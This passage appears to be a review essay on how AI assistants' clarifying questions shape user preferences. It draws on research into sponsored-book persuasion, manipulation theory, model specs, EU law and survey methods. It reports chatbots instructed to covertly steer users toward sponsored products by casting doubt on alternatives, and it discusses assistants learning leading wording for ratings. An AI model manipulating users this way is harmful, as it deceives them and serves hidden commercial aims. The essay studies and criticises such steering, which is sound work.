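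*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger study in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book that they would actually receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. Behind the scenes, the researchers had labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to one of five leading language models, which either only listed sponsored books first or had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

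| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column gives the average percentage of the books each person named as promoted that were in fact promoted. People who noticed no steering were scored as zero.

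Putting the sponsored books first did little, which fits the evidence that order matters less in short lists. The persuasion made the difference, and much of it consisted of raising doubts about other books and describing them in a few flat words. These two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise, but this is a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. Such tactics fit easily into a question, such as "Would you like the beach, or a walking holiday if you don't mind some rain?"

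These experiments test what a model can do when told to promote a product. They don't show that any company gives such instructions. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less to gain from any particular booking, and one that steers users too hard may lose their trust.

### Whether it lasts, and whether noticing helps

People can correct some of a leading question's effect when the assistant shows them what it found. In the GATE study, for example, people caught some mismatches once they saw real articles. But a user who said "beach" sees only beach resorts, and Zheng and colleagues found that people seem to check less after answering questions.

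Salvi and colleagues tested how firmly people stood by their choices by letting them swap the book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in every version, with no reliable difference between people whom a chatbot had persuaded and people who had chosen freely. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the swap again. Among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, a drop of roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it.

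This only loosely supports the assumption in the package-holiday example that converted users are about as happy as the rest, because nobody had read the book yet. The chatbots also picked sponsored books from among the closest matches to what each person had asked for, so the steered choice was probably never terrible. And a user can prefer this book to a dollar even if they would have loved another book more.

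The claim that users don't notice is the weakest of the five as it stands. In the experiment by Werner and colleagues, 61% of participants thought the assistant was trying to influence them, and it still influenced them, though less than it did the others. In the book study, warning participants beforehand and labelling every sponsored book lowered the share who chose one by only 5.7 points. That drop could be chance, but the margin of error also allows a drop of around 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. The comparison is between groups from two experiments run about two weeks apart. Röttger and colleagues showed writers pop-up messages, some warning that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Writers edited the AI's paragraphs no more often than before and liked them just as much.

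The argument depends on users not correcting for the lean, and these results support that better than they support the idea that users don't notice it. One result in the book study is reassuring, which is that chatbots instructed to stay unnoticed were less persuasive than those without that instruction (40.7% against 61.2%). They were still nearly twice as effective as the search page.

### What the evidence is missing

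No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned users to leading or neutral versions of an assistant's questions about their preferences, then compared what they ended up with. The evidence for the whole argument is therefore indirect. Each step has support, but from a different setting: survey questions for the first, political paragraphs for the second, and book recommendations for the fourth.

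Zheng and colleagues compared asking with not asking, and kept their questions as balanced as possible. Each question offered two answers, each with one benefit and one drawback, and two researchers had rated the questions beforehand for whether they brought out preferences that mattered. The study therefore did not test slanted questions.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wording in a much simpler setting. Participants learned the scoring of a delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes, normally by answering "Which path do you prefer?" An algorithm that learns from such answers has to assume how people judge. They might go by the points collected along the route shown, or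 by how far its moves fell short of the best ones available.

The researchers reworded the question to encourage one way of judging or the other. People's answers moved closer to the intended pattern, though reliably only for some patterns and some versions of the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted answers that an algorithm could learn from more accurately, which is a benign aim. They specified that they were changing how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That distinction is easy to draw in a game with fixed scores, where everyone knows what a coin is worth.

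## Helping someone form a preference, and manipulating them

Outside a game, people often don't know how much each option is worth to them. Someone buying walking boots for the first time can give a size, a colour and a budget, but probably not a preferred lug depth, and may never have heard of lugs, the ridges on the sole that determine which ground the boots can safely handle. In *Beyond expert users*, Irena Saracay, Ludwig Schmidt and Carlos Guestrin use this example to argue that people can't answer questions about features they don't know exist. An assistant that only asks neutral questions fails these users, but one that teaches them about lugs will also affect which boots they want.

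### Preferences that need an example or an explanation

Saracay and colleagues use terms from economics to sort a product's features by what a person needs before they can form a preference. People can judge a search feature, such as price or size, without help, so asking them is enough. With an experience feature, they know what they like when they see it, so they need examples. A credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, requires knowledge they lack, so they need an explanation. For a holiday, the budget is a search feature and the feel of a resort is an experience feature. Whether to insist on ATOL protection, a British scheme that covers customers if their tour company collapses, is a credence feature for most people.

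The researchers tested this on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Participants got a question about each of ten features and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both kinds. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. These percentages count any written answer as a preference. They show that help gave people something to say, but they don't show whether different examples would have led to different answers.

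The researchers also built a benchmark, COSHOP, in which a language model plays a shopper based on a real person's record of buying clothes or rating films or books. An assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items from a catalogue of tens of thousands. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the last item the real person bought or rated highly.

None of the five models tested got above 56% in any of the three areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it had all the shopper's preferences from the start, but 27.6% when it had to draw them out. All five models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said. Newer models have replaced all five, so the scores may be out of date.

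In this benchmark, the shopper prefers whatever value the target item has for each feature. The assistant's messages can add to the features the shopper has a view on, but they can't change the target. If the target is a wool sweater, a shopper who learns about fabrics will want wool, whether the assistant said that wool is warm or that it itches.

The assistant can therefore fail to bring out a preference but can't distort one. Training on such shoppers would improve a model by teaching it to explain more, but wouldn't penalise it for explaining only one side. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by assuming that a single message is enough to form a preference and that shoppers never revise one. Each shopper would still have a fixed target if either assumption were dropped.

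### Secrecy, intent, incentives and harm

An account of manipulation should allow the explanation of lugs but rule out some other kinds of influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews four ideas that such accounts draw on: covertness, intent, incentives and harm.

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. People can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and they may fail to resist it.

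Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. This leaves out a common case. In the experiment by Werner and colleagues, most participants suspected that the shopping assistant was trying to influence them, and it influenced them anyway. They hadn't agreed to it, but nobody had coerced them, because they could still choose the other product.

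Leading questions are hard to judge by this test because the user sees the word "relaxing" but doesn't see that it influenced them, or that the assistant could have left it out. Whether the influence is covert depends on how much a person has to know about it, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any one answer fits every context. Asking people whether they noticed is also unreliable, since "Did the assistant try to influence you?" itself encourages a yes.

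If manipulation required intent from the developers, the holiday planner would not count as manipulative, because its developers never set out to send anyone to the beach. Carroll and colleagues apply intent to software without supposing that it has a mind. They count a system as intending something if its behaviour can be understood as the result of planning towards an objective. One sign of such intent is that the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. To test the planner, a developer could retrain it on simulated users for whom the phrase "everything taken care of" makes package holidays less appealing. If the new planner switches to another phrase that sells packages, the old planner probably used the original phrase for its effect. If the new planner keeps the original phrase, that phrase probably came from travel brochures.

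Even a planner that adapts might have learned to do so in training and plan nothing during a conversation. The philosopher Marcia Baron's account of manipulation by people requires only that they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. That description could fit a company that trains its assistant on ratings and never checks how the assistant's questions affect users.

A system has an incentive to influence users when doing so raises its training score, as the leading question did in the package-holiday example. Developers can use incentives to decide where to look for problems, but a system can have an incentive and never act on it. It can also mislead people by accident, without any incentive to do so.

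If harm were the test for manipulation, many leading questions would pass. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Users who would enjoy a beach holiday and a walking holiday equally are no worse off if an adjective in the question leads them to choose the beach. The definition also needs a point of comparison, and the result could differ depending on whether that is a neutral question, a default applied without asking, or no assistant at all. Some people would add that steering someone wrongs them even when the result is good.

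Some researchers have proposed a stricter rule that treats all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that students can meaningfully consent to software that orders maths exercises to help them learn, even though its purpose is to change what they believe. A user who types "I've no idea what I want, help me decide" has also consented to some influence, but hardly to a phrase included because packages get better ratings.

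### Reasons and tricks

Another way to define manipulation is by how it works on a person's mind. In his survey of the main accounts, the philosopher Robert Noggle groups them by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, tricking people or pressuring them.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too broad if it includes every influence that isn't an argument. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking give smokers no new information, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that the pictures are clearly manipulative. Every list also has an order, which influences people without giving them a reason.

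Noggle argued in a 1996 article that manipulation is a kind of trick, in which the manipulator tries to lead someone away from the beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator thinks would suit the situation. On this account, a friend who thinks you need a rest and calls the beach relaxing is giving you a reason to go, while a travel agent who calls it relaxing but expects you to be bored there is manipulating you, even though the words and their effect on you are the same.

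It is harder to apply to an assistant because it's unclear what a language model takes to be a good reason. As a rough substitute, a developer could give the same model the user's details in a separate conversation and ask for a balanced comparison of the three holidays. If the comparison describes the beach resorts as crowded in September and the walking as gentle, a question that calls only the beach relaxing conflicts with the model's own assessment.

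### Whether the person would approve

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea of nudges, wrote in 2008 that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden asked how anyone could tell whether a nudge met this test, and Sunstein replied in 2018 by separating three kinds of case.

Some people already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them satisfy it, as when a route planner finds the quickest way to the airport. Others want help with self-control, such as a user who asks the assistant to keep them within a budget. In the remaining cases, people would be content with any of several outcomes, or the nudge itself creates the preference by which they later judge it. Sunstein accepts that the test doesn't give a single answer in these cases. They include the user who chose the beach because of an adjective, so the test is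 least useful for the people whom leading questions affect most.

Sugden's objection goes further. In a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued that many economists picture a person as a rational chooser with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychology. On this view, the economist's job is to work out what the inner chooser would have wanted. But suppose Joe takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front, and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even if he could reason perfectly and knew everything about nutrition, he might still want cake more when it is in front of him, without having made any mistake in reasoning. There may be no inner Joe with a settled preference about cake. Sugden would rather judge arrangements by whether they give people the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want.

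People sometimes recognise their own inconsistencies as mistakes, which counts against the strongest version of Sugden's view. Several of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed their answers once they saw the conflict. But the two who stood by their answers, even after hearing how a seller could exploit them, look more like Joe. So an assistant can't assume that every user who contradicts themselves has an underlying true preference.

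Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about influence directly. Facebook, for example, could ask how much time someone wants to spend on the site next month, and later whether they approve of how their habits have changed. This gives users a say, but the company has a conflict of interest, and because these are preference questions too, whoever words them can lead the answers.

### Values behind preferences, and limits on changing them

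Some researchers think the problem starts with the assumption that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On this view, a stated preference is evidence of what someone values, but it can be poor evidence.

Their critique covers a formula that many training methods use to turn people's choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of choosing option c is

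P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))

where U(c) is the option's expected worth to the person and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. Applied to the package-holiday example, the formula shows how a leading question misleads a system that learns this way. After the neutral question, users split evenly, so a program using this formula with β = 1 would conclude that packages and independent trips are worth the same on average. After the leading question, 80% say "package", and the program would conclude that packages are worth ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 more. The formula allows for random mistakes but not for a push in one direction.

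Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. With such standards, we can criticise a leading question without first discovering what the user "really" wanted. For example, a good human travel agent who hears "that would probably be easiest" would ask what the client hopes to make easier. The approach works less well where people disagree about what a good assistant does.

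Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also reject fixed preferences as a target, and describe elicitation as "itself an intervention in preference formation". Since systems can't avoid influencing people, Kanwal and Tran propose limits on that influence. A system shouldn't set someone's short-term wants against their deeper values, and the person should endorse the outcome when they look back. It shouldn't worsen any false beliefs behind their preferences. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

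They also limit how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences. If θ stands for the person's preferences at time t, π for the assistant's way of behaving and π₀ for a baseline, the rule is

d( E[θ | π], E[θ | π₀] ) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance, E is an average over the ways the interaction might go, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any moment. A second limit caps the total over time.

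The rule compares averages, so it can miss pushes in opposite directions, just as a split ballot can. It can also penalise good teaching, since a buyer who learns about lugs may go from no preference to a firm one in a single message. Kanwal and Tran recognise part of this problem and say that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor. They leave the choice of baselines, distances and thresholds to others.

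The limit on false beliefs would stop an assistant from giving the wrong date for the last ferry, but not from staying silent about cheaper rooms, because silence leaves the user's beliefs as they were. Keeping options open may be the most useful limit for users who are unsure. It counts against making a non-refundable booking when the user has only said "probably".

### Survival figures from a doctor

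These tests are hardest to apply when the influence is open, accurate and perhaps unavoidable. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues described the results of two treatments for lung cancer. Some participants read how many people survived. Out of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. Out of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five. Other participants read the same results as numbers of deaths. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those who read about survival and 44% of those who read about deaths, and the wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

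A doctor has to describe the results somehow. One who quotes survival figures out of habit hides nothing and isn't trying to steer the patient, so the tests of covertness and intent don't identify any manipulation. The harm test can't be applied until someone knows how the patient weighs the coming year against the next five, which is the preference in question. Patients might well approve of whichever treatment they had.

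Noggle's account gives a clearer answer. A doctor who thinks patients should consider both descriptions, but gives only the one that leads more of them to choose surgery, is manipulating them, even if surgery is the better treatment. The doctor who gives only that description out of habit isn't manipulating them, though they may influence just as many people. Habit is also a weaker excuse once the doctor has read McNeil's results. A company that has measured how its health assistant's wording changes patients' choices is in the same position as a doctor who has read those results, but with far more patients.

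### Emissions that nobody asked about

Suppose a user asks for help planning a trip from London to the south of France without mentioning the climate, and the assistant replies, "The train would produce far lower emissions than flying. Would you like to look at trains?"

The statement is true and the user can see it. By Saracay and colleagues' reasoning, it may even be good service, because it raises something relevant that the user may not have considered. But true statements can also be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes. The stories make flying seem more dangerous than the speaker believes it is.

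The emissions remark needn't involve any such distortion, since the train's advantage is real. It matters more whether the assistant also gives the facts that favour the plane, such as the journey time. An assistant that gives the price, time and emissions of every route is harder to fault, though it still chooses to include emissions and leave out, for example, the airline's record on workers' pay.

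No fact-based test can settle whether the assistant should mention emissions. Some users would be annoyed to learn afterwards that it had left them out, while others think an assistant should stick to their request unless told otherwise. Leaving emissions out isn't neutral either, because it favours whatever people choose when they aren't thinking about the climate. Sunstein's test doesn't help if the user would be content with either trip. The best case for mentioning emissions is that a user who doesn't care can easily ignore one sentence, while a user who cares may not think to ask. But the same argument would justify mentioning many other things, so it can't justify mentioning emissions alone.

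### Raters who learn to answer predictably

In their delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded the question and also tried training people to judge routes the way the learning algorithm assumes. Developers using reinforcement learning from human feedback have reason to do the same, because raters who follow a shared rule give answers that are easier to learn from.

Training raters counts as instruction by every test so far, because the raters know about the training, agreed to it, and aren't tricked. But their answers also shape the assistant that other people use, and those people haven't agreed to any of this. The tests were designed for one party influencing another, so they don't cover influence that passes through a rater to other users.

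In the delivery game, the strangers would lose nothing, since the points determine which route is better. No points determine which reply is better for someone who is grieving or choosing a career. If a company trains its raters to prefer brief replies, their ratings will become more consistent and look like strong evidence that people prefer brevity, and the assistant will learn to be brief. Companies can reasonably train raters to check facts or follow a written standard, but it is a mistake to then describe the results as what people want.

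### Company rules

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version of its rules organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This seems to favour teaching a user about lugs.

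*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and may raise such points. For instance, it could help someone reflect before sending an angry email they might regret. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

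This is a sensible middle position between Sunstein and Sugden, because the model can help the user reflect without claiming to know what they will conclude. It would also count against a planner that silently chooses the beach. It doesn't clearly apply to a leading question, because a user who answers one has made a decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

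Older parts of OpenAI's rules come closer. In its February 2025 announcement *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda", and the accompanying rules counted selective emphasis as a possible form of steering. But a bias that a model picked up by accident is hardly an agenda. The October 2025 *Model Spec* also commits OpenAI to not letting anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, one of the "red lines" that Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. That commitment could cover a business that instructs an assistant to mislead its customers, but not a loaded adjective that a model uses by accident.

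Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only where they are accurate and relevant. It also describes influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

The explanation "I called the beach relaxing because you said you were tired" would pass that test, but "I called it relaxing because people who read that word give higher ratings" would not. However, a model may have no reliable access to why it produced a particular word. It might sincerely give the first explanation when the second is true, so the test would catch planned manipulation better than a habit acquired in training.

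### The law in Europe

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. One ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

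The question about a relaxing beach would change some users' decisions. But nobody chose the word "relaxing" purposefully, it barely impairs anyone's ability to decide, and going on a pleasant beach holiday isn't a significant harm. An ordinary leading question about preferences is therefore almost certainly legal under the Act.

The answer could differ for a question that leads someone towards a risky loan or away from a medical treatment. According to the Act's introductory text, the provider needn't have intended the harm, and harm can accumulate over time, so years of slightly slanted questions about someone's savings could in principle qualify. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

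European consumer law sets a lower bar. The 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices can apply when a trader's conduct would lead an average consumer to make a purchase they wouldn't otherwise have made, with no need to show significant harm. It also treats hiding the commercial purpose of a practice as a misleading omission. A travel company would be at risk if it earned an undisclosed commission on package holidays and had its assistant ask questions slanted towards them. An accidental slant would probably not be covered by the directive, which generally also requires the trader's conduct to fall below the expected standard of care. A company would find it harder to call the slant accidental if it had run a split ballot, seen the leading version raise the share of users buying packages by 30 percentage points, and kept it for that reason.

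## Asking in less leading ways, and what remains

A company that wanted to remove such a slant rather than profit from it would have to decide what counts as a neutral question. A neutral question might be one that doesn't lean towards any answer, which would rule out the word "relaxing". It might be one whose answers stay the same when the wording or order changes, so that a user who picks the beach from one list would also pick it from a reordered one. Or it might be one whose answers people still endorse once they have seen the alternatives and had time to think.

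A question can meet one of these aims and miss the others. A user with no settled view may pick the beach from a plainly worded list and the walking holiday from the same list in reverse order. Another may ask for an all-inclusive hotel however the assistant words the question, because their family always stayed in one, and later realise they never liked eating at fixed times. A user who has wanted the beach since January will say yes to a question heavily slanted towards it and never regret the choice.

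No question is neutral if that means having no influence on a preference the person is still forming. As Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) write in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, "Every value elicitation method affects the values being elicited." A more realistic goal is to treat the listed options equally, but a question that does this can still disadvantage an option it leaves out, as "Beach or walking?" may do to a week at home. The question also has to reveal something about what the user wants, which tossing a coin doesn't do even though it treats the options equally.

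### Remedies from survey research

The easiest remedy is to name both sides, as in "Do you favour or oppose this?" Schuman and Presser found that adding "or oppose" made almost no difference to people's answers, whereas adding an argument for the other side did. Changing "Would you like a beach holiday?" to "Would you like a beach holiday or not?" therefore probably helps little. The assistant would have to offer a real alternative and say something in its favour, and its choice of what to say can also influence the user's answer. Zheng and colleagues could check the balance of their questions in advance, but nobody does that for an assistant that writes its questions during the conversation.

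If an assistant asks an open question before showing a list, it can record what someone would say before the options influence them. If a user types "mostly sleep" and then picks the beach, the assistant has two pieces of evidence and can ask whether a beach resort is where they would sleep best. But people like to be consistent, so they may stick to a hasty first answer that they would otherwise have dropped after seeing the list.

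Shuffling the options, as Pew does, evens out the advantage of position only across many users. Voice assistants can also repeat the options, which helps because part of the order effect in spoken lists comes from people forgetting them. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* that AI interviewers can do this on request, which older automated phone systems usually couldn't.

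Asking a question in both frames shows whether the answer depends on the description. For example, a user might say no both to ruling out hostels and to staying in one, and neither answer alone would show that the user is lukewarm. Having people list the pros and cons before they choose may also help. In a 2008 experiment by Shaheen Almashat and colleagues, 102 students chose between medical treatments described in different ways. Students who chose straight away showed a framing effect in two of three cases, while those who first listed each treatment's advantages and disadvantages showed none in those two. With only about 25 students for each combination of description and method, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect.

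Asking again later shows whether an answer outlasts the conversation. People change their preferences while they are making a decision, and Simon (2008) found that such changes tend to fade afterwards. An answer repeated a week later is therefore better evidence of what the user wants than one repeated a minute later. For example, if a user tells an AI planner in March about a September holiday, there is time to ask twice.

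### Building a preference carefully

All these remedies are meant to keep the question from affecting the answer. Other researchers accept that it will, at least for complex and unfamiliar things, and try to help people construct their preferences well. Gregory and colleagues wanted survey designers to work as architects who build "a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the comparison with a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults in how people construct preferences.

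Payne and colleagues argue that the code should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. Someone predicting what shoppers will buy should reproduce the conditions in the shop, including the hurry, while someone designing a product or policy to suit people should help them think first. A holiday planner is closer to a designer, so its questions should do more than predict what the user would click on.

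Both groups were responding to a problem in environmental economics. Courts and governments sometimes need to put a price on something nobody buys or sells, such as a polluted lake, so economists ask people what they would pay to protect it. Gregory and colleagues doubted that people have such a figure in mind. They describe an experiment in which people compared the social cost of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. The first group rated alcohol deaths at 0.91 times the standard and the second at 0.89 times, which implies costs of $910,000 and $8,900. The two groups' ratings across all 34 causes had a correlation of 0.94, so they agreed closely on which deaths were worse, but their dollar values depended on the standard in the question.

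They proposed breaking the judgement into parts. An analyst first asks groups of affected people, including those with opposing interests, what matters to them about the lake. The groups score each feature from 0 to 100 and weigh the features against each other. The analyst then checks the weights for consistency. For example, if a change in A matters twice as much as a change in B, and a change in B matters four times as much as a change in C, then the change in A should matter eight times as much as the change in C. Finally, the analyst varies the numbers to see whether the result holds.

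A holiday planner could do something similar with one user.

| What matters to the user | Weight | Beach | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.5 | 90 | 40 |
| Scenery | 0.3 | 50 | 90 |
| Low cost | 0.2 | 40 | 70 |
| Weighted total | | 68 | 61 |

The beach wins by seven points. But if the weight on rest falls to 0.4 and the weight on scenery rises to 0.4, walking wins 66 to 64. Few people could say whether rest deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.4, so the planner should tell the user that the choice is close. The user should also choose the criteria in the first column, because a planner that listed only rest and cost would have favoured the beach before asking for any weights.

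When Gregory and colleagues proposed this method, they knew of no one who had used it to price environmental damage. They also conceded that some people find it repugnant to put numbers on such values.

### The panel on valuation surveys

*Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1995) recounts how the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel of social scientists in 1992 to assess how reliable these surveys were. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired it, and Schuman was a member. In its 1993 report, the panel kept the single overall judgement that Gregory and colleagues distrusted, but recommended getting it by asking people to vote for or against a programme that would cost a stated amount in tax. The panel thought most people would find it too hard to name a figure unaided, and that a list of figures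 would suggest an answer.

The panel recommended that people hear about other, undamaged natural places just before voting. They should be able to decline to answer, and the interviewer should then ask why without suggesting a reason. Designers should test whether their photographs sway people, and repeat the survey with new samples at different times. The burden of proof is on the designers, who must show, for example, that answers vary with the size of the damage. The panel still expected framing and question order to affect the results and knew of no automatic way to correct for these effects. It concluded that a careful survey could be the "starting point" for a court's assessment of damages.

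Carson and colleagues tested the advice to let people decline to vote. When they counted everyone who declined as a vote against, the split was the same as in a survey without that option. This suggests that many people with no view would otherwise have said no. An assistant that offers only "yes" and "no" may be recording some users' lack of a view as a refusal.

### Trials with patients

Values clarification means helping patients work out what matters to them in a medical decision. They might rank side effects, divide a fixed number of points between the features of two treatments, or talk through the choice. These exercises are often part of a decision aid, a booklet or website that also explains the options.

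Decision aids as a whole have strong evidence behind them. *The Meaning of Screening*, a 2026 article about prenatal testing, summarises a review of 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 people. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. The reviewers found no sign that the aids increased anxiety or regret. But most of this evidence is about how well people know the facts, and people can learn facts without getting clearer about what they want.

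*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 of the exercises to isolate their effect. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by about four percentage points, and made people feel slightly less conflicted (d = 0.20). Methods that calculate how well each option fits the person's answers, as in the holiday table, did best at matching choices to values.

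That benefit is modest, and it is hard to say exactly what improved. A patient who says avoiding side effects matters most, and then picks the treatment with fewer of them, counts as having chosen in line with their values, even if the exercise put side effects in their mind a few minutes earlier.

A later experiment shows how much results depend on the measure. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 people with experience of other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. One group did no values clarification exercise, and another ranked six features of the treatments. The third compared 12 pairs of invented treatments, which a program chose based on their earlier answers, and then saw which features mattered most to them.

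Neither exercise made people feel clearer or less conflicted overall. Ranking seemed to help older participants feel clearer, while younger ones felt clearer with no exercise. Choices matched values more often in the group that compared pairs than in the group that did nothing. However, the researchers added this measure after seeing other results, and calculated it differently for the two groups. They used the program's estimates for the group that compared pairs, and for the other group they used a ranking that people gave after stating which treatment they preferred. Some of the improvement may come from that difference.

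If the improvement is real, people's choices came to fit their values better even though they didn't feel any clearer. An assistant's satisfaction scores could then fail to reflect the benefit of careful questions, as they can with the harm of leading ones.

### What an assistant could borrow

The NOAA panel's advice on people who decline to vote fits assistants well. The panel expected some to be nearly indifferent, some to need more time or information, some to want the decision made another way, and some to be bored. An assistant could offer "I don't mind", "I'm not sure yet" and "What's the difference?" as separate answers, and it should stop asking if the user seems bored.

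An assistant should state its assumptions before it starts searching. "I'm assuming you'd fly" takes a second to read. It should also show what an answer changed. After the user picks the beach, it could add that this ruled out an inland cottage that costs £200 less and has no road nearby. It should do this without being asked, since people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues were least likely to catch mistakes on topics they had just answered questions about.

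Someone who gains from a particular answer shouldn't write the question. In lawsuits over environmental damage, the NOAA panel wanted both sides to approve the critical parts of a survey in advance where possible. A travel company that earns more from packages could have a consumer group approve a fixed question about packages and independent trips, or have a model with no information about commissions write the question. Either arrangement could still produce a biased question. A consumer group has its own opinions about holidays, and the model may still favour big brands because of its training.

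### Testing questions on random groups

The best check on a company's questions is a split ballot run on its own users. If about half of users would choose the beach, the company needs roughly 600 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference, and nearly 10,000 per version for a two-point difference. It should compare the versions by what users book rather than by their ratings.

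Assistants rarely ask two people the same question, so there may be no fixed wording to compare. The company can instead randomise the instructions, for example by telling the model in half of conversations to give one benefit and one drawback for every option. Software outside the model can shuffle the order of the options.

A company could detect wording that pushes equal numbers of people in opposite directions by asking everyone again a week later, repeating the question for a random half and rewording it for the rest. Suppose 15% of people change their answer when the question is repeated and 27% do when it is reworded. The rewording accounts for the extra 12 points, even if the total number choosing the beach stays the same.

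In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, published by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) say that the risk of using an AI interviewer grows with its freedom. The risk is low if the system only switches between text and voice, moderate if it paraphrases or translates, and high if it can change the wording of questions or write new ones. Nearly all of an assistant's clarifying questions are of the high-risk kind.

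A researcher who uses AI to draft a questionnaire can read it before anyone answers it. This is impractical when the AI writes questions live, so Rothschild and colleagues recommend checking the process. Researchers should try the system on a wide range of plausible answers, launch it on a small scale and read the transcripts for leading prompts. They should then regularly rerun fixed test scenarios, because a model's behaviour can change after an update. They should not leave the evaluation entirely to other language models, and this warning also applies to automated scoring of leading questions. Published surveys must disclose what the AI did, whether and how humans checked it, and how many humans responded.

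They also suggest treating each configuration of a model as one interviewer. Survey researchers use a correlation, ρ, to express how much answers depend on who asked. If each interviewer questions m people, the uncertainty in the results (their variance) grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ at 0.01 and 40 people per interviewer, the factor is 1.39. If one configuration questions 1,000 people, the factor is about 11, and the 1,000 answers are only as informative as 91 independent ones. To estimate ρ, a company would have to run several configurations side by side and see how far they differ, because with only one it can't distinguish the configuration's lean from a lean in the public.

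AAPOR's guidance is for people who create surveys and doesn't bind companies that make AI assistants. Pollsters also want every respondent to understand a question in the same way, whereas a good assistant adapts to the user. The advice on testing and monitoring therefore applies better to assistants than the advice on standardising questions.

### One question, rewritten

The table takes the holiday planner's first question and removes its leans one at a time.

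| Change | New wording | Lean that remains |
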